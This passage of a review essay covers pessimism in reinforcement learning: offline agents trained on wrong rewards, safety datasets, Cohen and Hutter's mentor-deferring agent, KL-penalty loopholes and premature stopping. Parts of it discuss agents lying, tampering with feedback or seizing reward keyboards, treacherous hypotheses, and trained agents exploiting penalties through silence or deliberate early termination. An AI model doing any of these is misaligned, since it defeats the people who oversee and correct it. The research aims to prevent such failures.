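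Staying upright also doesn't mean that the agent learned to hop well. The agent that lasted 959 steps scored 30.5 on the D4RL scale, far below an expert's 100. Since the hopper earns reward just for being upright, much of that score may have come from standing still.

The hopper-medium dataset, which comes from a partly trained policy, gives better evidence. These are ATAC's average scores on five of the fifteen walking datasets:

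| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | no falls to delete | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

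On hopper-medium, agents trained on the three useless rewards scored at least as high as agents trained on the true one, even with the falls deleted in both cases. They scored about twice as high as the recorded behaviour, while plain imitation reached 53.3. In this dataset an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that avoids falling has learned most of the task.

Shin, Dragan and Brown found something similar with a different offline algorithm, which could also learn well from zero or random rewards on walking tasks. Li and colleagues learned of this result after submitting their paper.

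This finding means that a high score on these benchmarks may be due more to the data than to how well the algorithm maximises reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control.

### Where the effect weakens or fails

Episodes of halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, never end early, so every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps and the data have no length bias. On data from a partly trained policy, ATAC with wrong rewards scored between 41 and 43, about the same as imitation. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, which mixes mediocre and expert runs, it scored between 41 and 46, well below imitation's 67.9. Because all the recorded runs reach the end of the episode, pessimism doesn't favour the good ones, and a misleading reward can steer the agent towards the bad ones.

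Diverse data weaken the effect in a similar way. The hopper-medium-replay dataset comes from many policies and contains many ways to stay upright. PSPI trained on the negated reward stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31, compared with 101 with the true reward. This is a safe failure if falling is the only danger. A broad dataset leaves more policies inside the support, so the wrong reward has more influence over which one the agent learns. Broad data also raise the best performance an agent can reach with the right reward, so a designer may have to give up some capability to get this protection.

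CQL did much worse. On walker2d-medium, where a two-legged robot walks, it scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the zero, random and negated rewards. It also scored only 2.1 with the true reward once Li and colleagues had deleted the falls from the data, so the wrong rewards may not fully explain the low scores. They suspect that training becomes unstable without any recorded endings. For safety, this is a worse failure than sensitivity to the reward, because deleting the falls is what makes the data safe. CQL, a popular pessimistic method, then produced a robot that fell after about 130 steps, down from 991. IQL also deteriorated, from 930 steps to 517.

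An agent can also be insensitive to the reward without being pessimistic. The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on hopper-medium under all four rewards. It is not trained to maximise return, so changing the reward labels has little effect on it.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose settings, which helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. For each dataset and each reward, they tried up to four settings that control the degree of pessimism, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best *true* score. On hopper-random, the chosen value of ATAC's setting was 100 for the true reward and 1 for the negated one. They then reported results from fresh runs, which removes some of the luck but not the advantage of choosing by true score. A designer who had only the wrong reward could not have chosen the setting this way.

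### Training on data without violations

A separate experiment tested whether safe data are enough to produce a safe policy when the reward is correct. Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for things like reaching goals or pushing objects, and incurs a cost when it breaks a safety rule. Li and colleagues took sixteen of its datasets, deleted every transition with a cost, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safety method on each task in an earlier benchmark. Those methods were given the full data, including the violations, and the cost limit.

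ATAC met the limit on nine of the sixteen tasks, in one case exactly. PSPI met it on six, and the best specialised method on seven. ATAC's result is respectable, given that its only information about safety came through deletion. But the limit was a total cost of 34.29, so an agent could break the rules repeatedly and still pass. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. Li and colleagues call offline RL "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe, and their theorem supports that under its assumptions, but in this test the algorithms were only often safe, and by a lenient standard.

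Most research on safe offline RL relies on recorded violations instead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses data containing both safe and unsafe trajectories. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs less labelling because it learns what to avoid from a few trajectories marked as bad and a large unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad ones. But where violations injure people or wreck equipment, there may be almost no recorded violations to learn from.

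In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified a problem with that situation. Suppose an operator halts a robot each time it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, because no collision has happened yet. But the robot is moving too fast to stop, and without the operator it would crash whatever it did next. Xue and colleagues call such states safe but infeasible, and a dataset can contain many of them without containing any violations.

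They deleted the violations from the data for 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks and trained six existing methods on what was left. Each method was safe on between zero and three tasks. Their own method, PROCO, supplies the missing knowledge in three steps:

1. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function, erring on the side of caution by also marking states close to a violation as unsafe. PROCO checks the function against the safe data and 100 recorded violations.
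2. A learned model of the environment simulates what could follow from recorded states.
3. PROCO scores each state by the worst violation that lies ahead under the safest available course of action, so a state from which a crash is unavoidable counts as unsafe already.

Adding PROCO to three of the existing methods raised the number of safe tasks to 8, 12 and 15, but reduced their rewards. For the method that became safe on 15 tasks, the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though without PROCO it had broken the rules on every task.

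These failures do not contradict the survival-instinct theorem. Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, and their cost limit was stricter, at 10. The safety methods that failed learn what is dangerous from recorded violations, so without any they treat all the data as equally safe. A sufficiently pessimistic value estimate should instead give low values to the speeding robot's last recorded state and the states leading to it, because the data contain nothing after that point. CQL's collapse on walker2d-medium is a reason to doubt that a neural network does this reliably.

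Another option is to impose the constraint explicitly. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this using the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis. Its method, OGSRL, trains a classifier to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that resemble the records, and rules out policies likely to stray from those combinations. It also sets limits on blood oxygen and urine output, because the records may include unsafe treatments.

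Yan and colleagues argue that CQL discourages unfamiliar actions but does not stop a series of familiar ones from leading to an unfamiliar state. In their simulations, CQL's policy visited many patient states unlike those in the records, and adding the classifier kept it much closer to them. Agreement with clinicians' decisions rose from 79% to 91%. Estimated mortality was 1.4% under the full method and 6.3% under the clinicians, but no patient received the treatments the method recommended. Adding the classifier to CQL raised estimated mortality slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%. The 4.9% figure is not necessarily better, because CQL's policy strayed into states where the estimates rest on little data.

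### Does this matter for the risks from advanced AI?

In an online debate among people who work on AI alignment, one participant cited the survival-instinct result as evidence that offline RL is robust to a badly specified reward, and therefore against the fear that a slightly wrong reward will produce a dangerous agent. A critic replied that the result is true but not very interesting, because an agent whose data contain no attempts at anything new has no evidence that new things are worth trying. Developers want AI systems that can do new things, so the critic argued that they will build those abilities with some other method, and the safety of this one will not carry over. On this view, pessimistic training limits capability too much to be relied on alone, although the critic allowed that it might still be useful as part of a larger system.

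A defender of the result partly agreed, but pointed out that the hopper had learned something new, since it could hop continuously after training on data in which it often fell over. The critic considered this a small extension of the training data. The serious arguments about AI risk concern systems that develop many new capabilities, and if AI never does, most of the risk disappears anyway.

The hopper example partly supports the defender, because an agent can stay inside the data at every step and still do something that no recorded run did. How much new behaviour this allows depends on what counts as a familiar step. A hopper that reuses recorded movements can hop for longer, but it will not learn to climb stairs. A coding agent may be able to do much more that is new, because ordinary edits can add up to an entirely new program. That weakens the critic's objection about capability, but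 it also weakens the safety argument, since ordinary commands can add up to a new kind of cyberattack.

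## Can pessimism keep a capable agent from doing something unprecedented?

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent whose safety guarantee extends to new combinations of familiar steps. The guarantee concerns *events*, which they define on the agent's whole history rather than single steps, so completing a cyberattack can count as an event even if every command in it is ordinary. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it.

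Unlike the offline learners above, this agent learns while it acts, in a single run with no resets. It can also hand any decision to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy. An agent in this setting needs some outside help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so an agent on its own can only guess.

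### How the agent decides

The agent holds a list of *world-models*. Each is a complete hypothesis about the environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. The list can be infinite, as long as it is countable. Every world-model starts with a prior weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter rescale values to the same range. At each step, the agent does the following:

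1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism.
2. It finds each policy's lowest expected value among the models it kept.
3. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and calls that value Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
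5. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, and the mentor looks better by 0.2, the agent defers 10% of the time.

For example, a coding agent might have three world-models and two options. It can patch a bug as usual, or delete and rebuild the production database, which nobody has ever done.

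| World-model | Weight | Value of patching | Value of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, gets 0.83 for rebuilding and about 0.58 for patching, and rebuilds. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent rebuilds too. A and B together weigh 0.95, so it drops C, which leaves worst cases of 0.8 for rebuilding and 0.5 for patching. With β = 0.96, it has to keep C, so the worst case for rebuilding falls to 0 and the agent patches.

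Fixing more bugs does not help the agent rule out C, because A and C agree about everything except the rebuild. A's weight stays exactly 14 times C's until someone does a rebuild. If the mentor does one and nothing goes wrong, C is refuted and the agent may rebuild databases from then on.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, but neither gives a time frame. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has already ruined everything passes a test of this kind, because no later action makes any difference.

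Protection from ruin therefore has to come from the safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Take any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor took the action that triggered it. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of μ, the true world-model, and c_E depends on how complicated E is.

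The proof uses a model like C. Alongside μ, the agent's list includes a model μ_E that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The ratio c_E is the weight of μ_E divided by the weight of μ. Until E happens, no evidence can change that ratio. Bayesian updating also rarely lowers the true model's weight by much, since the chance that μ's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably always keep μ_E among its top models, and the worst-case value of causing E will be zero. The agent then either finds something better to do or, if everything is worth zero, defers.

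β may need to be very close to 1. If μ starts with a weight of 0.01 and μ_E with a thousandth of that, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one ten-millionth. The agent must then consider some hypotheses to which it assigns almost no probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of μ before the agent makes its first decision.

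The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every computable world-model, but computing with such a list is intractable. The performance results also assume that the mentor's true policy is on the list of mentor-models and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, even though the agent believes that zero is possible. According to a forum post by michaelcohen (2020) with the same title as the paper, low rewards would undermine only the performance results, not the safety result.

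The event must also be one that a program can recognise within the computing limits of the agent's world-models, because μ_E has to contain a detector for it. The theorem covers actions that trigger E at once. Taking an action that will probably lead to E next year is a different event, and according to the same post, it may be too hard to compute to fall within the guarantee.

Finally, the mentor must not cause the event. This is a weaker requirement than having a supervisor veto dangerous plans, because people can avoid accidentally causing a disaster that they would not recognise in someone else's plan.

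A toy case in the paper shows that the agent can outperform its mentor and that the guarantee covers less than it seems to. The mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. Suppose the event to be avoided is an onlooker becoming 99% sure that the coin is biased towards heads. This would probably never happen with the mentor in charge, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is. By the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the final flip to the mentor. The agent can therefore create a situation in which an innocent action by the mentor causes the event.

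Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar results from a simpler design. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value but believes that rewards can be as low as −L, though actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose steady work earns 0.9 per step, and the agent gives an untried scheme a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −L. The scheme's expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01L, which is below 0.9 for any L above 9, so the agent keeps to steady work. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value drops to −1 or below, and also at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

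This random exploration gives a rate of learning, which the 2020 agent lacked. The number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Greater caution slows learning, because the main terms in the bound grow roughly with the square of L.

### Would a pessimistic agent lie or tamper with its feedback?

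Cohen adapts the idea to more conventional training in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. One program, the Adversary, learns a world-model that must fit the recorded observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available model. Within that limit, it is trained to predict low rewards for the agent. The agent then trains inside this world-model.

The safety case for honesty starts with training data that contain many lies, all of which received the lowest possible reward. Two hypotheses fit these data: people punish only the lies they detect, or every lie is punished. The first may well be more likely, and an ordinary agent that believed it would have a reason to lie undetectably. But the second predicts lower rewards, so the Adversary adopts it. Under that hypothesis, the agent is punished even when it tries lies too subtle for any human to catch. The same argument applies to tampering with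 feedback, where the hypotheses are that only failed tampering is punished and that all tampering is.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal version for an agent whose operators type in its rewards on a keyboard. The agent might think that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on which keys are pressed. Seizing the keyboard is an excellent plan if reward depends on the keys but a bad one if it depends on the operators' satisfaction, so a worst-case agent that keeps both hypotheses will leave the keyboard alone.

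All of this requires the punishing model to be among the plausible ones, just as model C mattered only when β was at least 0.95. Successful lies in the data make it less plausible. Suppose the "every lie gets punished" model assigns a 1% probability to a lie being rewarded. Each rewarded lie then cuts its weight by a factor of about 100 relative to a rival model that gave the reward a probability near 1, and five of them cut it by a factor of about ten billion. Cohen thinks it is easy enough to supply data in which lying was always punished. That seems right for statements that designers can check, but the training data also includes the agent's own experience, and a capable agent will say many things that nobody can check.

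*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the tampering case more exactly. Its proposal blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the monitoring system *records* harm. The two make identical predictions while the monitoring works, so a wide enough set of plausible theories contains both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system can block a first attempt. But once an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence for the second theory, and the first may drop out of the set.

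### Why staying close to a human-like policy can fail

A more common safeguard is a behaviour constraint. Developers train a language model on rewards but penalise it for moving away from a *base policy*, usually an earlier version of the model trained only to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail because the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do.

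The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the agent's behaviour is under its own policy than under the base policy. If an agent always does something that the base policy would do with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats.

Suppose people never wipe the production database, but the base policy, trained on limited data, gives wiping it a 1% chance. By the standards of training, this is a good prediction, since people's divergence from the base policy is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always wipes the database has a divergence of just 4.6 nats from the base policy, but an infinite divergence from people. Training a predictor makes the first divergence small, but it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting the gap between the second and third.

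The problem is worst in new situations. An open-minded predictor has to give some weight to the hypothesis that people will behave normally until an event E occurs and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. This hypothesis has the same structure as μ_E and is equally hard to refute before E happens. If it takes 20 more bits to write down than the hypothesis that people will always behave normally, it keeps about a millionth of the weight. Once E happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it acts afterwards.

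More data on human behaviour hardly raises that penalty. It does so only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an older open-weight language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. The more positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies, the more reward the agent earned. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. They capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

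The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's transcripts over those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time and over those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time.

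A cap of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents found a behaviour whose probability the base model overestimated. Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token but did not make silence rarer, and with a cap of 20 nats they made it more common. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long-running agent is behaving like its base model.

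The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer a predictive model into simple behaviour unlike a human's. It does not show that an agent would do anything dangerous this way. Silence is a mild failure, and Mixtral is not the ideal Bayesian predictor of the theorem. The experiment also did not test the argument's claim that the policies that best maximise reward are simple.

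The proposed remedy replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It relies on a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
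|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Run tests | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Wipe database | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities for actions add up to 0.79, so it asks the human for help with the remaining probability, 0.21. If the true model of the human is among the plausible models, the imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to do something. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so capping the first also caps the second. In this example, if even one plausible model rules out wiping the database, the penalty for wiping it is infinite.

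The drawbacks are that the agent must sometimes ask instead of acting, and that staying near human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to train such an imitator. They mention an ensemble of models as a possible step, but would not endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible unless they had strong reason to think it covered every plausible model of the human.

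### Computation and the choice of prior

Nobody can run the 2020 agent except with very simple world-models. Cohen and Hutter concede this and expect that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will carry over to pessimistic agents. But an approximation may lose the safety result, as michaelcohen's post acknowledges. Bengio and colleagues describe some of the obstacles. A system would have to search for a cautious but plausible theory whenever the agent acts, and the agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate of harm. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) introduced a much faster way to estimate uncertainty with one family of statistical models, but that is still far from a general-purpose agent.

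Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks for help when its situation is too unlike any it has met before, without using Bayesian reasoning. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. This requires a trustworthy measure of similarity, and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If situations vary along ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

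Another objection is that the results depend on the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which an agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent then follows that policy, however foolish, and never learns that its expectation is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as acting on hypotheses drawn at random, can alleviate this. Cohen and Hutter's agent also draws hypotheses at random, but it leaves the exploring to the mentor. Once the mentor has departed from the policy without harm, the agent learns that its expectation was wrong. A bad prior can therefore keep the agent below the mentor's level for a very long time, but not forever.

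A critic raised a harder version of the objection in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum debate about the pessimistic imitator. The critic imagined many "treacherous" hypotheses that each predict the human perfectly until a particular moment and then make one catastrophic prediction. If those moments differ, the imitator may have to ask for help at every one, so the number of questions could grow in proportion to the number of treacherous hypotheses that have more weight than the true one.

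Cohen answered that ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses, and that the treacherous ones should not be simpler than the truth, because they have to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The critic replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it. If the treacherous hypotheses were 100 bits shorter than the true one, there could be about 2^100 of them. The debate did not settle whether treacherous hypotheses are shorter than the true one, and the practicality of the method depends heavily on this.

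### An agent that can't act

For any action, someone can invent a hypothesis under which it ends in disaster, such as Cohen's example that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. At a high enough β, the agent has to take such hypotheses seriously, and if there is one against every action, it always defers. The theorem that deferral dies out does not specify when. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, questions how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that justified confidence in its safety. The main criticism from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, was that there may be no single setting that rules out every catastrophe and still leaves the agent useful enough to replace other methods.

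Bengio and colleagues saw the trade-off in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. When the set of plausible theories was large, their safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With a small set, the safeguard rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At intermediate settings, the safeguard did about as well as a simple average over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

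The standard reply is to give the agent more evidence, since each harmless action by the mentor refutes the hypotheses that predicted disaster from it. Cohen also suggests making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and neutral about other matters, such as ferries. That would make the agent more useful, but designers would again have to name the dangers in advance, and avoiding that was much of the original theorem's appeal.

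Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), observe that imprecise beliefs do not in themselves justify pessimism. The reason to count ignorance against an action has to come from what is at stake. An agent that wrongly leaves the database alone can rebuild it next week, but if it wrongly deletes the database, it may be unable to recover it.

Cohen uses this asymmetry to argue that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true when waiting is safe and a competent mentor is available. A participant in the forum debate worried about cases where waiting isn't safe, such as a world that depends on many cautious systems, all of which stop to ask for help at the same moment. Another participant answered that developers could start with a single system and have it work out how to organise the rest.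 But a single agent can also stop at a bad moment. A coding agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

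## Does pessimism about the steps ahead make an agent stop too early?

It can, because most pessimistic methods subtract a penalty at every step. An agent that works for ten more steps collects many penalties instead of the one it would get for submitting now. It may therefore submit a mediocre patch when more work would have improved it, an error called *premature commitment*. But these penalties can also make an agent work for too long. Which error occurs depends on how uncertain the agent is about submitting, the sign of the reward, the value the agent assigns to unknown futures, and how the log records endings.

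No published experiment appears to have varied the strength of pessimism and measured when agents stop. The case that pessimism affects stopping rests on a derivation, with indirect support from experiments on rewards and endings.

### One penalty against eleven

Suppose the coding agent has a working but incomplete patch. Submitting it now has an expected score of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.05. Ten more steps would raise the expected score to 0.90, but each step has a penalty of 0.03, and submitting at the end still has a penalty of 0.05. The example leaves out discounting, which would give the agent a separate reason to hurry.

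Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the end. Submitting the finished patch is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Each of the ten steps before that is worth 0.03 less than the one after it, so the first is worth 0.55. Submitting now is worth 0.65, so the agent submits and gives up 0.20 of expected score.

More generally, let S be the expected score from submitting now and C the expected score after n more steps. The agent carries on only if

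C − S > n · u + u_end − u_now

where u is the penalty on each step, u_now the penalty on submitting now, and u_end the penalty on submitting later. In the example the last two cancel, so the break-even penalty is 0.20 / 10 = 0.02 per step. If the penalty is one over the square root of the number of records, a penalty of 0.03 corresponds to about 1,100 records of each step, and the agent needs more than 2,500 before it will carry on. If the same improvement took a hundred steps, it would need more than 250,000 records of each.

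This mistake is consistent with the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, which bounds the loss by twice the total penalty along the better path. Here that bound is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, and the agent loses 0.20.

The problem comes from adding up the penalties. In a one-time choice, such as picking a medical treatment, each option has a single penalty, as in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025). If the agent could treat "finish the patch" as one option with a penalty of 0.05, it would compare 0.85 with 0.65 and carry on. Jin and colleagues' method needs a penalty at every step because each backup can have its own error.

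The effect is strongest at the start of a long task. Suppose the patch would still score only 0.70 if the agent submitted it partway through, because the improvement comes with the last step. With seven steps left, carrying on is worth 0.64 and the agent submits. With six left, carrying on is worth 0.67 and the agent finishes. The agent would therefore finish a job that someone else had half done, but would not start the same job itself.

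More data should shrink the step penalties. But the penalties may partly measure chance, as Ni and colleagues point out for the variance of an ensemble of learned models. If so, an agent working on a project with flaky tests will keep some tendency to stop, however much data it has.

### When the same rule keeps the agent working

Now suppose that the agent has not tested its patch, and that the log contains only about eleven submissions of untested work. The penalty on submitting immediately is about 0.30, which lowers its value from 0.70 to 0.40. Carrying on is still worth 0.55, because the ten steps include running the tests. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps working, as it would whenever the penalty on submitting immediately exceeded 0.15.

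In every row of the table below, carrying on is really the better choice.

| Change to the original example | Submit now | Carry on | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.55 | submits |
| Penalty of 0.01 per step, from a larger log | 0.65 | 0.75 | carries on |
| Penalty of 0.30 on submitting untested work | 0.40 | 0.55 | carries on |
| Extra reward of 0.02 per step | 0.65 | 0.75 | carries on |
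| Cost of 0.01 per step | 0.65 | 0.45 | submits |
| Log stops after five of the ten steps, and anything beyond counts as zero | 0.65 | 0 | submits |

An agent can also keep working too long. Suppose the ten steps are routine test runs and small edits with a penalty of only 0.01 each, and the edits make the patch slightly worse, lowering its expected score from 0.70 to 0.65. The agent values carrying on at 0.65 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.50 and submitting the untested patch at 0.40, so it keeps editing when it should have submitted.

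Conservative Q-learning (CQL) behaves differently because the size of its reduction depends on how common an action is in the log. If the older agent submitted in 90% of such states, CQL lowers the estimated value of always carrying on by 9α at that decision, where α is the strength of the pessimism, and the value of always submitting by about 0.11α. Later steps add no further reduction if the older agent always took the same ones after carrying on. The new agent then stops too early when α is above roughly 0.022, whether the remaining work takes ten steps or a hundred. If the older agent carried on 90% of the time, the larger reduction would instead apply to submitting. CQL therefore tends to make the new agent stop where the older one usually stopped.

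### The sign of the reward

A penalty on each step affects the agent's choice in the same way as a small negative reward. Learning algorithms usually assign a value of zero to everything after an episode ends, so an agent prefers to stop if it expects only negative rewards from continuing, and to continue if it expects positive ones.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small environments that expose this bias. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can.

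Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's and uses the result as a reward. In a test of three implementations, one matched the expert in EarlyTerm− but did worse than random in EarlyTerm+, because its learned reward was biased towards negative values. The other two were biased towards positive values and had the opposite results. An algorithm could therefore score very well on a benchmark only because its bias towards ending or continuing suits the task.

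These algorithms were not pessimistic, and the experiment varied only the sign of the reward. A researcher could test the effect of pessimism by gradually raising a per-step penalty in EarlyTerm+. A penalty above 1 would make every net reward negative, so a pessimistic learner with no lower limit on its values should switch from staying to leaving once the penalty passes 1.

The bias also appears in robots that learn by trial and error. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained two algorithms to balance a simulated double pendulum in episodes that ended when it fell. With the original positive rewards and a value of zero after a fall, they scored 5,501 and 8,662 on average. Kobayashi then subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them all negative, and both scores fell to about 36, roughly the reward for four steps. The subtraction would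 have been harmless if it had also applied after the fall, because every policy would have lost the same amount. But the value after a fall stayed at zero, so falling avoided further negative rewards.

A physical robot with five motorised joints showed the same failure. It hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. The reward was always negative, and an attempt ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after an ending was zero, the robot learned to exceed this limit as fast as possible.

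The sign may even be an accident of training. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from human comparisons in tasks without discounting. They found that the effects of errors in these rewards depend on the highest total an agent can earn by going round a *loop*, a series of steps that returns it to the same state.

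Suppose a coding agent can reformat a file and then undo the change, and an error in the learned reward makes each round worth +0.01. Without discounting, the agent gains by repeating this forever. A pessimistic penalty of more than 0.01 per round would make each round's value negative, so the agent would do better by finishing. Here, pessimism's push towards stopping helps. However, the penalty shrinks as the log gains examples of the loop, and a log from an agent that often repeats the loop could contain thousands.

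### What the agent assumes beyond the data

When the log has no data on what comes next, a pessimistic algorithm needs to assign it some low value. If rewards can't be negative, zero is a natural floor because it is the worst case. In its proofs, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* sends any step outside the well-covered part of the data to an absorbing state, as MOReL does, so an unknown future counts as an ending. Submitting a patch with any positive penalised score then has a higher value than trying something unrecorded, which is why the agent submits in the last row of the table.

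*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also replaces any negative target for an action outside the data with zero. The aim is to stabilise early training, when both the values and the uncertainty estimates are inaccurate.

A floor of zero stops being pessimistic once steps carry a penalty. Suppose that each tool call carries a penalty of 0.01, success earns a reward of 1, and recorded attempts at a difficult bug take twenty calls and succeed 10% of the time. Following the log is worth 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. If an unrecorded command is valued at zero, it looks better than anything in the log, so the agent has a reason to run it, even though the floor was meant to keep the agent to recorded actions.

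Li and colleagues avoided this in their grid with a key and lava. For each type of reward, they set the floor by taking the lowest return still possible, subtracting all the uncertainty penalties that could still accumulate, and subtracting 1 more. This made any unrecorded future worse than any recorded path, so pessimistic value iteration found the key whatever the reward. With a reward of zero everywhere and a floor of exactly zero, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the key.

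### When an ending counts as familiar ground

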